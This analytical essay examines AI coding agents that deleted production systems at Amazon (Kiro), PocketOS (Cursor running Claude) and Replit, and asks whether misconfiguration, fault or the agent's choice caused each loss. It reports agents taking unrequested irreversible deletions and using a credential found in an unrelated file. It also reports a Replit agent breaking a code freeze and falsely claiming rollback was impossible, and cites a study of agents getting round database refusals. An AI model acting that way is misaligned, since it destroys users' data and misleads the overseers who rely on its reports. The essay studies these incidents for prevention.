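# When an AI agent solves a problem destructively: misconfiguration, technical fault or the agent's own choice

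## The dispute over the Amazon outage and the three explanations it raised

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it run commands and change computer systems over many steps, whereas a chatbot only produces text. Companies use agents to write software and to repair it while it runs. Some agents have deleted databases or shut down working services during this routine work, and people then disagree about whether the agent or whoever set it up was at fault. One such disagreement concerns an Amazon outage in mid-December 2025. Customers in part of mainland China lost access to AWS Cost Explorer, a service for checking what they spend on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing division. Amazon's engineers had been working on the system with an AI agent.

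### Two accounts of one outage

The outage became public two months later, late on February 19, 2026, when the Financial Times published an account based on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which relays that account, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. Amazon employees also told the newspaper about another incident involving a different Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

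Amazon replied within a day in a public post, attributing the interruption to user error, specifically a "misconfigured role", meaning a named set of permissions that allowed more than it should have. The company wrote that this was "the same issue that could occur with any developer tool", with or without AI, or with an engineer's manual action. Only Cost Explorer had gone down, in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions. Computing, storage and databases kept running, and no customer had asked about the interruption. A spokesperson told Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters that the region was one of two in mainland China. The company had also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

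Amazon rejected the newspaper's claim that AI had caused the outage. It also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but an AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened, but in another part of Amazon.

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration to compare with the reported 13 hours. It stressed that, by default, Kiro asks for approval before taking any action, but did not explain whether Kiro had asked in December, whether someone had approved, or whether someone had switched the default off. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause, but according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, it never shared the report publicly.

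The claim that matters most for judging the agent therefore rests on unnamed people. Amazon's silence on it lends only weak support. The company contradicted what it thought it could in the newspaper's story, but it may have had several reasons for not discussing the inner workings of an outage. It also had a commercial reason to keep AI out of the story, because it sells Kiro to customers and, Engadget reports, its leadership had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use of the tool by its own staff. Corey Quinn, a consultant on AWS bills and a persistent critic of the company, emphasizes this motive. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) recalls no earlier case in which AWS published a post demanding a correction to coverage of a routine disruption. He also describes the act more precisely than anyone else, as a teardown and replacement through CloudFormation,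 the AWS service that builds systems from written templates, but he names no source and Amazon has not confirmed it. Amazon's motives affect how we should read its statement but are very little evidence of what happened in December. The unnamed employees may have had motives too, since the company was, on Quinn's account, laying off thousands of people while pressing the rest to use AI.

One consequence is not in dispute. After the outage AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live system that customers use.

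### From a request to a deletion

Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who works on agent safety, defines an agent as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An engineer types a request, for instance to find out why a page shows an error and fix it. The harness, the software around the model, passes the model this request along with standing instructions and a list of the tools it may use. The model writes a command as text, such as one that lists the servers in use. The harness runs the command and returns the result to the model, which writes the next command, and so on until the model reports that the job is done. Brooker notes in *Agent Safety is a Box* (2026) that the model can affect the world only through the tools. An AWS scientist described the harness to Fortune (2026) as essentially an operating system that sits on top of the model.

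In this loop, the engineer may write one sentence, and the agent then issues dozens of commands that no person wrote or read. Each command depends on what the model has taken in so far. Fortune's article explains that agents left to reason for long without checking the actual system build up assumptions about it that become less accurate, and then issue commands based on them.

Before carrying out a command, a computer system checks credentials, such as a password or a secret key, to establish who is issuing it. The system then looks up its permissions for that identity, which determine what actions it will allow. AWS groups permissions into roles, and Amazon described one of these roles as misconfigured. An agent on a developer's computer has no credentials of its own unless somebody creates them. AWS explains on its security blog that assistants such as Kiro take their credentials from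 the developer's local environment, and that developers often use administrator roles for this, or even roles meant for production. With those shared credentials, the system allows or refuses a deletion by the agent just as it would if the developer had issued the command.

A role of this kind can work well for years when a person holds it. AWS gives the example of an administrator who may do anything in a storage service. The administrator has such broad access because they know the context, recognize production data and judge what to delete and when. An agent with the same role lacks that judgment and can make thousands of calls in seconds. The role's permissions always went beyond its authorization, meaning what the system's owner had agreed to, but the administrator had the good sense to stay within what was authorized.

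The reported plan to delete and recreate the environment could be sensible or destructive, depending on which environment it was. An environment is everything a service needs to run, including servers, databases and network settings. Engineers usually keep at least two. Production serves the customers, while staging is a copy on which engineers try changes first. Deleting a staging environment and rebuilding it from its templates is a normal way to get rid of an obscure fault, since no customer depends on the copy. The commands to do this in production can be the same except for a name, but they leave customers without the service until the rebuilding is finished, and any data that existed only there may be lost.

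That is also why some engineers focused on access rather than on the agent. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, and that nobody should have so much access without peer review, "AI or not".

### Fault, misconfiguration or choice

Three explanations are available when an agent's work ends in damage.

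A technical fault occurs when software or hardware does not do what its makers built it to do. Cost Explorer itself had one in July 2026. *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* (Dina, 2026) reports that a unit-pricing error in the service produced estimated bills of up to $2.5 trillion, and that one user with $0.19 in charges received an estimate of $2.5 billion. *A bug in AWS has caused some customers' bills to spike* (Shanklin, 2026) quotes an Amazon statement that the displayed estimates did not reflect actual usage and charges. As reported, the error was in the calculation and did not involve access permissions.

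A misconfiguration is a setting made by people, such as an overly broad permission, that allows something they should have prevented. In 2025, an Amazon Q extension for a popular code editor turned out to contain malicious instructions. TechTarget quotes AWS's explanation that a GitHub token was "inappropriately scoped". GitHub is a site where developers store code, and a token is a credential that a program uses in place of a password. This one allowed more than its task required. Software that accepts such a token is working as designed, and the mistake is in the permissions people set.

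An agent makes a destructive choice when it chooses a damaging or irreversible action that nobody asked for as a way to complete its assigned task. In the same security guidance, AWS describes a hypothetical agent that is analyzing storage costs, concludes that frequently used production data is unused, and deletes it to save money. Even if every program in the chain worked, and the agent had permission to delete files because its job included removing ones that really were unused, its choice to delete those particular files would still need explaining.

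Here, "choice" means that the agent could have used more than one command, no person had specified which, and the model's output determined which one it used. This definition doesn't depend on whether agents have intentions. Brooker has a similar reservation about calling agents creative. He writes that the word implies something is happening that really isn't, but he finds it useful as a mental model.

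Not every machine that acts unattended makes a choice in this sense. In October 2025 a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, and the company blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget. That was a technical fault. Ordinary automation follows steps that its programmers wrote in advance, so one can find the error by comparing what it did with what they meant it to do. AWS makes this distinction in a post on securing agents, saying that traditional software executes deterministic instructions, whereas an agent uses a language model to plan and carry out a sequence of actions. An agent can delete an environment even when the software has no bugs, because no line of code specified what it should do in that situation.

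Neither side in the Kiro dispute alleged a technical fault. Amazon blamed misconfiguration, while the newspaper's sources described what would be a destructive choice by the agent if nobody had asked for the deletion. Both accounts can be true, because an engineer's role can be too broad and the agent using that role can choose deletion. Amazon denied that the agent's choice helped explain the outage. Determining how far that denial holds requires tests that compare the explanations.

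### Three things "distinct" can mean

Much of the argument over agents is about whether destructive choice is a distinct failure mode (a particular way a system can fail) or only misconfiguration under another name. People who argue about this often mean different things by "distinct". They may be referring to the cause of the damage, who is responsible for it, or what would prevent the next case.

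An agent's destructive choice is a distinct cause if it contributes something to the damage that permissions and bugs do not explain. Amazon denies this in its remark about any developer tool. An engineer with the same role could indeed have typed the same deletion, but would have had to decide to do so. The role's permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but not how likely an engineer or an agent is to go through with it. In its own guidance, AWS treats the likelihood as different, warning that a role designed around human judgment becomes riskier when an agent inherits it. Amazon did address likelihood once, telling the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, The Decoder reports. That claim is relevant, but Amazon's published reply contains no count of mistakes with and without AI that outsiders could use to check it.

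An agent's destructive choice also differs from a bad setting if it makes someone responsible who otherwise would not be, such as the company that built the agent rather than the engineer who ran it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organizations to name the people responsible for their agents, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). An organization that does so has someone to hold to account whatever caused the damage. In the Kiro case the distinction makes little difference to outsiders, because Amazon built the agent, employed the engineer and ran the service, so a Cost Explorer customer would complain to the same company under either explanation. It mattered more inside Amazon, because "user error" blames an employee, and Quinn's angriest charge is that the company sacrificed its engineers' reputations to protect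 its tool. If another firm had bought Kiro and lost an environment in the same way, the builder and the operator would have been separate companies with opposite interests in how to describe the event.

Destructive choice is also distinct in its remedy if preventing it takes a measure that a company would have no reason to apply to its human staff. Peer review for production access is not such a measure as Amazon words it, because it covers anyone with that access, although Quinn describes it as review of AI-generated changes. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, proposed one that does qualify. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* reports that he wrote in November 2026 that an agent should at most inherit the permissions of the human operating it, and in many cases should have far fewer. The AWS guidance describes one way to give an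 agent fewer permissions than its operator. Certain AWS servers mark each request they pass on from an agent, so a company can write a rule that refuses marked requests to delete but allows the engineer's own.

A case can be distinct in one of these senses and not in another. Amazon's position comes close to an example. The company attributed the December outage to an ordinary misconfiguration, which is not a distinct cause, but AWS recommends permissions designed specially for agents, which are a distinct remedy. These positions are consistent, since a wrong setting could have caused the outage even if agents should have tighter settings than people. But the recommendation is in some tension with the comparison to any developer tool, because the reason for tighter settings is that agents behave differently from other tools.

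In the hypothetical storage case, the agent's mistaken conclusion that live data was unused would be a cause of the loss in its own right, even if its permissions were sensible and its software worked. But the company using the agent would still be responsible, and would owe its customers an explanation just as it would if an employee had deleted the data.

A later incident at Amazon involved AI but no destructive choice by an agent. In March 2026 the company and the Financial Times quarrelled again, this time about outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting for which the document was prepared. In its second public rebuttal, Amazon acknowledged that in one incident an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that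 an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company called the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept as stated, since the tool's bad inference contributed to the incident. But a person reading the same wiki page could have drawn the same conclusion, the engineer carried out the act, and the fix Amazon described was to update its internal guidance.

Engineers reportedly gave Kiro a task, and the agent then acted. Whether its action counts as its own choice depends on what the engineers had asked for, which commands Kiro issued and whether anyone approved them. Amazon has published none of these details.

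## Establishing what the agent did and what it was told

On April 24, 2026, two months after the Kiro dispute became public, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Outsiders know much more about this deletion than about the one reported at Amazon, because PocketOS and its cloud provider, Railway, each published an account that included the command. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the day after the deletion. Railway's account is Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

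### The order of inquiry

An investigator of such a case needs six things, and it helps to collect them in this order:

1. The task as worded. A summary written afterwards may already contain a view of what the job included.
2. The instructions in force: the standing rules that came with the harness, the rules in the project's own files, and anything the user said earlier in the conversation.
3. The permissions held: every credential the agent could reach, what each one allowed, and what its creator had meant it for.
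4. Each command and its result, with times.
5. What the agent had read before the damaging command, such as error messages, files and lists of resources.
6. Which data survived, where, and when the people involved learned of it.

The task and the instructions come early because they establish what the user had authorized. Someone who starts from the damage will be tempted to treat the permissions as a full explanation, since some setting always turns out to have allowed the deletion, or to remember the instructions as clearer than they were. Recovery comes last because it affects the harm but not the agent's choice, which can't depend on a backup the agent doesn't know about.

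### PocketOS, from the task to the recovery

Crane calls the job "a routine task in our staging environment" but does not quote the request. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. While working, it encountered a credential mismatch, meaning that a key or password did not match what the system expected. The wording of the request matters because it could show whether the agent was told only to find out why staging would not connect or to get it working again. Even the second request would not invite changes to production.

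Two of the agent's instructions are known, both from its reply when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. One, apparently a project rule, was an order never to guess, written in capitals and with an expletive. The other was not to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Git is the program developers use to track versions of their code, and the rule's examples, such as a forced push, are ways of overwriting that history. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, but the agent treated the rule as covering it and called the deletion "far worse than a force push". A sensible engineer would read the rule the same way. Still, Crane's claim that the agent admitted to violating every safety rule it had goes further than the wording he quotes. He adds that the rules are consistent with Cursor's documented system prompt (its standing instructions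 to the model) and with PocketOS's project rules, but he prints neither in full.

The agent needed a token to delete anything at Railway, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses under which its services appear. Crane says that nobody at the company knew it could also delete volumes. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports his reply to a critic who objected that he was blaming everyone except PocketOS: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, telling ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" was "granted a fully permission API token". "Granted" suggests that someone handed the token over, but Crane and Abdelwahab both write that the agent found it.

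The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the company commands. The request consisted of the instruction volumeDelete and the identifier of one volume, a unit of disk storage. The deletion took nine seconds by Crane's account. The API carried it out at once, although anyone deleting a volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. Crane prints no other command from the session, and he doesn't say whether Cursor prompted anyone to approve this one or whether someone at PocketOS had allowed it to run commands without approval. Amazon left out the same information about Kiro.

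The identifier is the best clue to what the agent had read. A model could hardly have guessed such a string, so it must have appeared in some earlier text. If that text was a list that labeled the volume as production, the agent had access to the decisive fact. If it was a staging configuration file that happened to point to the live volume, it could have misled a careful engineer too. Abdelwahab calls the volume a production volume, while the agent later wrote of "a staging volume" and of an identifier that environments might share. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says where the identifier came from.

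When Crane posted, more than 30 hours after the deletion, he believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume, because Railway stored them there and warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". PocketOS had restored a three-month-old copy and was rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Abdelwahab later explained that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Leib dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to Sunday, April 26. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces the post with the date April 27, possibly because of a time zone difference. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, while PC Gamer reports only that Railway recovered a more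 recent backup. On either account, the loss of three months of records that Crane had described became an interruption of about two days.

Crane and Cooper agree that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Crane's complaint of 30 hours without an answer is consistent with this only if they made contact late. But Crane's post includes an early reply from Cooper, that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", and later a complaint that Cooper has not responded publicly. A reliable timeline would require the messages themselves.

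Crane and Abdelwahab agree about the unrequested deletion and the token on the developer's machine, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Railway's servers could record the request and its token, but Abdelwahab presumably learned from Crane what the agent had been doing before that, and Crane may have learned part of it from the agent. For this reason, The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be skeptical of the details. Press reports also introduced errors. Leib's article describes Cursor as Railway's own code editor, although Crane treats them throughout as separate vendors.

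### Whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token

Crane and Railway disagree most sharply about the token. Crane writes that "every token is effectively root", meaning all-powerful, and that Railway offers no way to limit one by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab answers that this token had account-wide access, the broadest kind, and that "the right scope existed".

Railway's documentation contradicts Crane on environments. In January 2026, Railway's *Public API Reference* already described a project token that worked in only one environment of one project. A token of this kind for staging could not have worked in production.

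Crane is closer to the truth about whether tokens can be limited to particular operations. Railway's current documentation, *Public API*, lists tokens that reach a whole account, one workspace, or one environment, but none that could change domains without also being able to delete volumes. A separate mechanism lets users approve specific powers, but Railway built it for outside applications that act on a user's behalf. It may have been possible to limit a token by limiting its user's role. When mariocodesforfun asked for a read-only token in the Railway forum thread *API Token Read Only Access*, the reply was that tokens should inherit the access of the user they belong to. Months later, another user in the thread was still asking for a read-only token, for peace of mind when working with AI agents.

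The project token had also been awkward to use. In an older forum thread, *API key with restricted scope?*, pascal kept getting refusals with one, and someone, apparently from Railway's staff, advised using an account token instead. Eventually pascal worked out that project tokens needed a different header (a labeled line sent with the request), which the documentation did not mention at the time but did show by January 2026. Project tokens also could not run every query. Abdelwahab concedes that the process of creating a token also did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

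Even a project token might not have prevented the deletion. Crane wanted to manage domains for PocketOS's services, and if those were the live services, he would have needed a token for production. The agent could then have used that token to delete the production volume, unless Railway bars project tokens from deleting volumes, a restriction that does not appear in its documentation. Crane was wrong that every token had full permissions, but Abdelwahab's "right scope" would have prevented the deletion only if the domain work was in another environment. The record of the token's creation and the list of domains it managed would show whether it was.

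Crane also objects that Railway was promoting a new connection for AI agents, built on the same system of tokens. Abdelwahab replies that this connection uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Their disagreement has no bearing on the cause, because in April the agent did not use this connection but sent its request directly to the API.

### Replit and the broken code freeze

As far as is known, nobody at PocketOS mentioned deleting volumes before the agent deleted one. In an earlier case, an agent did what its user had forbidden. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a browser-based platform with an agent that builds software from plain descriptions. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. He had already declared a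 "code and action freeze", and according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, his directives included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* dates the deletion to July 18.

Unlike the git rule at PocketOS, this instruction needs no interpretation to cover a deletion. But the freeze only narrowed the agent's authorization. It left the agent's permissions unchanged, including direct access to production databases during development sessions, which SaaStr later named as the biggest issue. Lemkin discovered this limit two days later. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes him as saying that "there is no way to enforce a code freeze" in such products, and that the agent broke another freeze seconds after he posted this.

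Lemkin said he had told the agent something eleven times in capital letters. In The Register's account, this remark follows his complaint that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 records of fictional people, so it should not count as eleven warnings against deleting the real database.

The Replit deletion is better supported than most of what the PocketOS agent did, because Replit admitted it. Amjad Masad, the company's chief executive, wrote that its agent "deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable (Fortune, 2025). Replit ran the platform, could inspect its own records, and had a strong commercial reason to deny the story if it was false. Masad also promised a postmortem to determine what had happened, according to NDTV. Replit does not appear to have published one, and the wording of the task and the command that deleted the data remain unknown.

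### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

Both agents confessed when their users confronted them. The one at PocketOS wrote "I violated every principle I was given", and the one at Replit called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". The headlines came from these confessions, and Crane presents his agent's as "the agent on the record, in writing".

A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes a command, by continuing the text in front of it. When Crane asked why, that text presumably included the rules, the deletion, its result and his question. The model had no stored record of its reasons, so it produced an account that fitted the conversation. That account may well be true, since the conversation contains real facts about what happened, but the model could have written the same words if something else had led it to issue the command.

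The wording of the question makes this worse. Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" His question already stated the act, its extent, the lack of permission and the freeze, so the agent's yes added almost nothing. He then asked it to rate the severity of its actions out of 100, and it answered 95, which nobody could check against a log. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cites earlier studies in which AI agents behaved sycophantically, telling users what would please them. Someone who has just lost a database and asks an accusing question is likely to get an apology that accepts the accusation.

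In the Replit case, Lemkin checked one of the agent's statements and found it false. The agent had told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, had described rollback as covering "any database changes". Fortune reports that Lemkin concluded he should also have challenged the agent's statement that it had deleted the database, because that too "was wrong". Masad's admission suggests that this conclusion went too far, unless Lemkin meant only that the data still existed. But the false statement about the rollback was harmful, because anyone who believed it would have stopped looking for the data.

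A transcript could confirm some claims in the agent's confession at PocketOS more easily than others. The agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that it had not read Railway's documentation on volumes. Both claims are easy to check against the requests it received and the files it opened. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That claim describes a belief it held before the act, so it can be checked only if the agent wrote something similar at the time. The interpretation of the case depends on this claim. If it is true, the agent was mistaken about what it was deleting, but if it is false, the agent may have had the right information and deleted the volume anyway.

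People who comment on such incidents often overlook the difference between what a log would show and what the agent said afterwards. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione, the head of the security company Keeper Security, calls the agent's explanation revealing because it "articulated that it guessed", and concludes that this was an access control failure. He may be right, but the evidence for his conclusion is the over-powerful token, not the agent's confession. Similarly, the Replit agent said it had "panicked" after its database queries returned nothing, and SaaStr's later account repeats the word, in quotation marks, as part of the explanation of what went wrong. A log would typically show the empty results, but the only source for the panic is the agent's later account.

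Engineers' explanations after the fact are sometimes wrong too, but engineers have some memory of the moment, which investigators can probe with questions about details. An investigator could try a rough equivalent with an agent by loading the saved conversation up to the deletion several times and asking each copy a neutral question about what had happened and why. If the answers varied, the original confession would be weak evidence. Consistent answers would be harder to interpret, because all the copies would be reading the same conversation and might draw the same plausible story from it.

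### Better records and their limits

Records made before anyone knew the outcome are better evidence than explanations given afterwards. The most useful is the harness's transcript, which contains the user's request, the standing instructions, and every command and result in order. For PocketOS, it would show how Crane or a colleague worded the task, how the agent found the token, and where it got the volume's identifier. Some models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a harness can save that text. If the agent wrote before the deletion that the volume belonged to staging, that would be much stronger evidence of a mistaken belief than the same statement made in reply to Crane, because no accusation had yet shaped it. The written reasoning could still be an incomplete account of what produced the command.

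A transcript has to show what the model received at each step. A rule in a project file is weak evidence of what the model was told if the harness never loaded the file, or dropped the rule when it shortened the early part of a long conversation. The transcript should also include the harness's settings, which show whether it asked for approval and who gave it.

The cloud provider's logs have the advantage that neither the agent nor its user wrote them. According to Railway's documentation, each error it returns includes an identifier that its staff can use to find the exact request. But such logs identify a credential, and the agent was using PocketOS's. Railway's log could therefore prove that the token was used to delete the volume, but only a record from the developer's computer could show that the agent used it. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point told ITPro that every agent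 needs its own account and audit trail, which would make it possible to distinguish the agent's requests from its user's.

Neither Crane nor Railway has published such records beyond the one command, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported on the recovery. A complete transcript could show that the word "production" appeared next to the volume's identifier in the agent's input, but not that the word influenced what the model did next, since a model can receive a fact and still issue a command that ignores it.

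Authorization can also remain uncertain when every message has survived. Lemkin had put his limits in writing, but as far as anyone has reported, PocketOS had never told its agent not to use tokens it found. Crane would presumably have refused if the agent had asked to use one, but no log records this, so an investigator has to infer it from what Crane wanted done.

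## Testing the three explanations against each other

Even a complete transcript of the PocketOS session would not show which of the three explanations is right, because the deletion could do harm only if several conditions held at once. To test the explanations, an investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened if one of those conditions had been different.

### Changing one thing at a time

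To test for a technical fault, the investigator asks whether the damage would still have happened if the software had worked correctly. If not, a fault contributed to it. For example, Cost Explorer would not have shown a trillion-dollar estimate in July 2026 if its unit prices had been correct.

To test for misconfiguration, the investigator narrows the agent's permissions to what the task needed and changes nothing else. Hindsight can distort the judgment of what the task needed, because anyone who knows that the agent used a token to delete a volume can describe a token that would not have allowed it. A fair comparison uses the permissions a careful administrator would have chosen beforehand.

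To test for a destructive choice, the investigator asks whether a competent person with the same task, access and information would probably have left the system intact. If so, the agent's choice contributed to the damage.

More than one of these changes can prevent the same event. If a deletion required both a broad permission and an unusual choice by the agent, changing either would have prevented it. In much of the public argument about agents, people show that one change would have prevented the damage and wrongly conclude that the other would not have.

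### The Kiro outage under each comparison

Neither Amazon nor the newspaper's sources alleged a bug in the December outage, so by either account, repairing the software would have made no difference. Kiro requests approval by default, and a fault could have contributed if that request failed to appear, but nobody has claimed that this happened.

Narrowing the permission probably would have prevented the outage, because Amazon itself described the role as misconfigured. The newspaper's sources, who described broad permissions and a missing second approval, did not contradict this. But Amazon has not published what the role allowed or should have allowed. The engineers who maintain Cost Explorer need some permission to change it in production. If a correctly configured role would still have let them replace parts of its environment, correcting the role might not have stopped the deletion.

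Nobody outside Amazon can make the third comparison without knowing what the engineers asked for or approved. If an engineer requested or approved a rebuild, a person in Kiro's place would have carried it out too, and the agent made no destructive choice. Quinn mockingly paraphrases Amazon's statement as claiming this, that "the AI did exactly what it was told to do", but Amazon never wrote that. If the engineers asked for a small repair, the answer depends on how someone who knew the service would have made it. Even that person might have chosen a rebuild if the templates were reliable and the expected interruption was short.

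So Amazon has at most supported the second comparison. To rule out AI as a cause, it would have to show that an engineer without Kiro would probably have deleted the environment too.

### The case that misconfiguration explains everything

Amazon's position is stronger than this gap suggests. *The AI Didn't Go Rogue*, an article by lawyers on the legal commentary site Mondaq, argues for it more fully using the PocketOS case. The lawyers list four failures of governance: the token allowed far more than managing domains, Railway's API deleted the volume without a confirmation or a delay, the backups were stored with the live data, and nobody had configured the agent to require approval for irreversible commands. The remedies for all four are decades older than AI agents. The lawyers add that the lesson would apply to any employee or contractor who takes a foolish shortcut.

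Everyone with access to a system makes mistakes, and no training can eliminate them. If a single mistake can destroy a company's data, the company will probably lose that data eventually, and it hardly matters who makes the mistake. The company can also inspect and correct permissions before any harm occurs, whereas it can only estimate what an agent will do.

A case from the security company Bluebear supports this view. In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) describe three developers who had switched off their agents' approval prompts to save time and whose machines held credentials for production databases. During debugging, two of the agents deleted tables in production. Both were scratch tables that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild, so no production data was lost, but nothing in the setup would have distinguished a scratch table from a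 critical one. Salomon and colleagues conclude that the company should fix this combination of settings, because it persists and the next task could produce a different command. They offer the case as an illustration and have not released the underlying records.

The lawyers' article repeats the claim that every Railway token has full permissions, which Railway's documentation contradicts, and it calls the deletion command "unauthenticated", although the agent used a valid token. These errors do little damage to the argument. A bigger problem is that the lawyers themselves describe a difference between the agent and an employee. They write that a human developer would usually have gone through several confirmation prompts and "a moment of serious deliberation" before deleting a production database. The prompts are part of the system, but if a developer would also usually have stopped to think,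 then it mattered that an agent was doing the work.

### Why a permission does not select the act

The PocketOS token allowed the agent to delete the volume, but also to look up which environment the volume belonged to. The token had been in a file since someone created it for the domain work, and no one is reported to have used it to delete a volume before. Its permissions alone do not explain why the agent sent the deletion instead of a harmless request. Salomon and colleagues emphasize settings, but they also write that approving a capability "does not authorize every effect for every task".

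An experiment can separate the two factors better than an incident can. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, built a fictional shop with production and staging data and copied it into nine kinds of database. They gave AI models ordinary requests with an unmentioned hazard, such as cleaning up staging over a connection that also reached production. In one condition, the agent had whatever access the database's quick-start instructions provide, usually full control. With that access held constant, between 3.0 and 16.8 percent of trials ended in permanent loss of protected records, depending on the model.

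More than half of the trials with losses involved only a backup copy of one table, often because the request told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the copy was not on it. Counting only original records, the range was 1.5 to 8.1 percent. The models were all small enough to run on a laptop, so commercial agents may behave differently. Still, permissions cannot explain a difference between models that had the same permissions. Wording can matter too. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, a 2026 paper, simply removing a declaration of consent from the prompt raised the rate of out-of-scope actions by Anthropic's Claude Code from 0.0 to 17.1 percent.

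Kaya and colleagues also tested narrower access, mostly following the database vendors' advice. The effect depended on which commands the narrower role blocked. On Valkey, a database that keeps its data in memory, losses of original records fell from 11.1 percent of trials to none. Nearly all the losses had come from commands that empty an entire database, which the narrower role blocked. On PostgreSQL, a widely used conventional database, agents caused 21 such losses in 432 trials under either level of access. Most came from commands that the narrower role still allowed, because an ordinary application needs to delete and update records.

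Some agents also worked around a refusal. When the task was to free disk space and the database blocked the agent from emptying or dropping a table, the agent deleted rows from that table instead in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. In 24 of 4,032 trials with narrow access, the agent read an administrator's credential that the researchers had planted in a table and used it, much as the PocketOS agent used a token from an unrelated file.

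In a separate part of the study, the researchers used a script to run a fixed list of mistakes, with no model involved. The narrow role stopped every attempt to drop a table, but it never stopped a cleanup meant for staging from running against production, because it allowed the same commands in both places. Misconfiguration therefore explains a loss only if different permissions would have prevented it while still letting the agent do its job. For some of these losses, none of the permissions the researchers tested met both conditions.

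### Active failures, latent conditions and unsafe control actions

Safety researchers had terms for combined causes long before AI agents existed. The psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures, the errors and violations of people working directly with a system, from latent conditions, the weaknesses that designers and managers left in it earlier. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, attributed several disasters to a combination of many factors, "each one necessary but singly insufficient" to cause them. At PocketOS, the deletion request corresponds to the active failure. The latent conditions include the token's broad permissions, its presence on a developer's computer and an API that deleted volumes immediately.

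Reason wanted investigators to look beyond the worker who made the last mistake. In disputes over agents, people may instead overlook the agent's own act, because a company that sells an agent has a reason to talk about latent conditions such as a badly configured role. Ignoring either the conditions or the act is an example of what Thomas (2015), in training slides on accident analysis, calls "root cause seduction". People who believe that an accident has a single root cause have an illusion of control, and they keep fixing symptoms while similar accidents recur.

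Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies system safety, analyzes accidents by looking at the commands that control a system. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines an unsafe control action as one that "in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard". A controller, which may be a person or a program, can go wrong in four ways: failing to give a needed command, giving a harmful one, giving a command at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continuing it for too long or stopping too soon. The handbook's main example is an aircraft's automatic braking system, whose intended function is unsafe during a normal takeoff.

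The reported deletion at Amazon fits this form. Kiro gives the command to delete the environment while customers depend on it, and the hazard is that they lose the service. If an engineer should have rejected the plan and did not, the missing rejection is a second unsafe control action.

Leveson and Thomas also keep an unsafe command on their list when a backup system should catch it, because the backup may fail and nobody would deliberately design a controller to issue the command. By the same reasoning, Kiro's deletion was an unsound command even though a narrower role would have blocked it. But the method considers worst cases and doesn't estimate probabilities, so it can identify the agent's command as something to prevent without showing that a person would have issued it less often.

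### Amazon's March 2026 case

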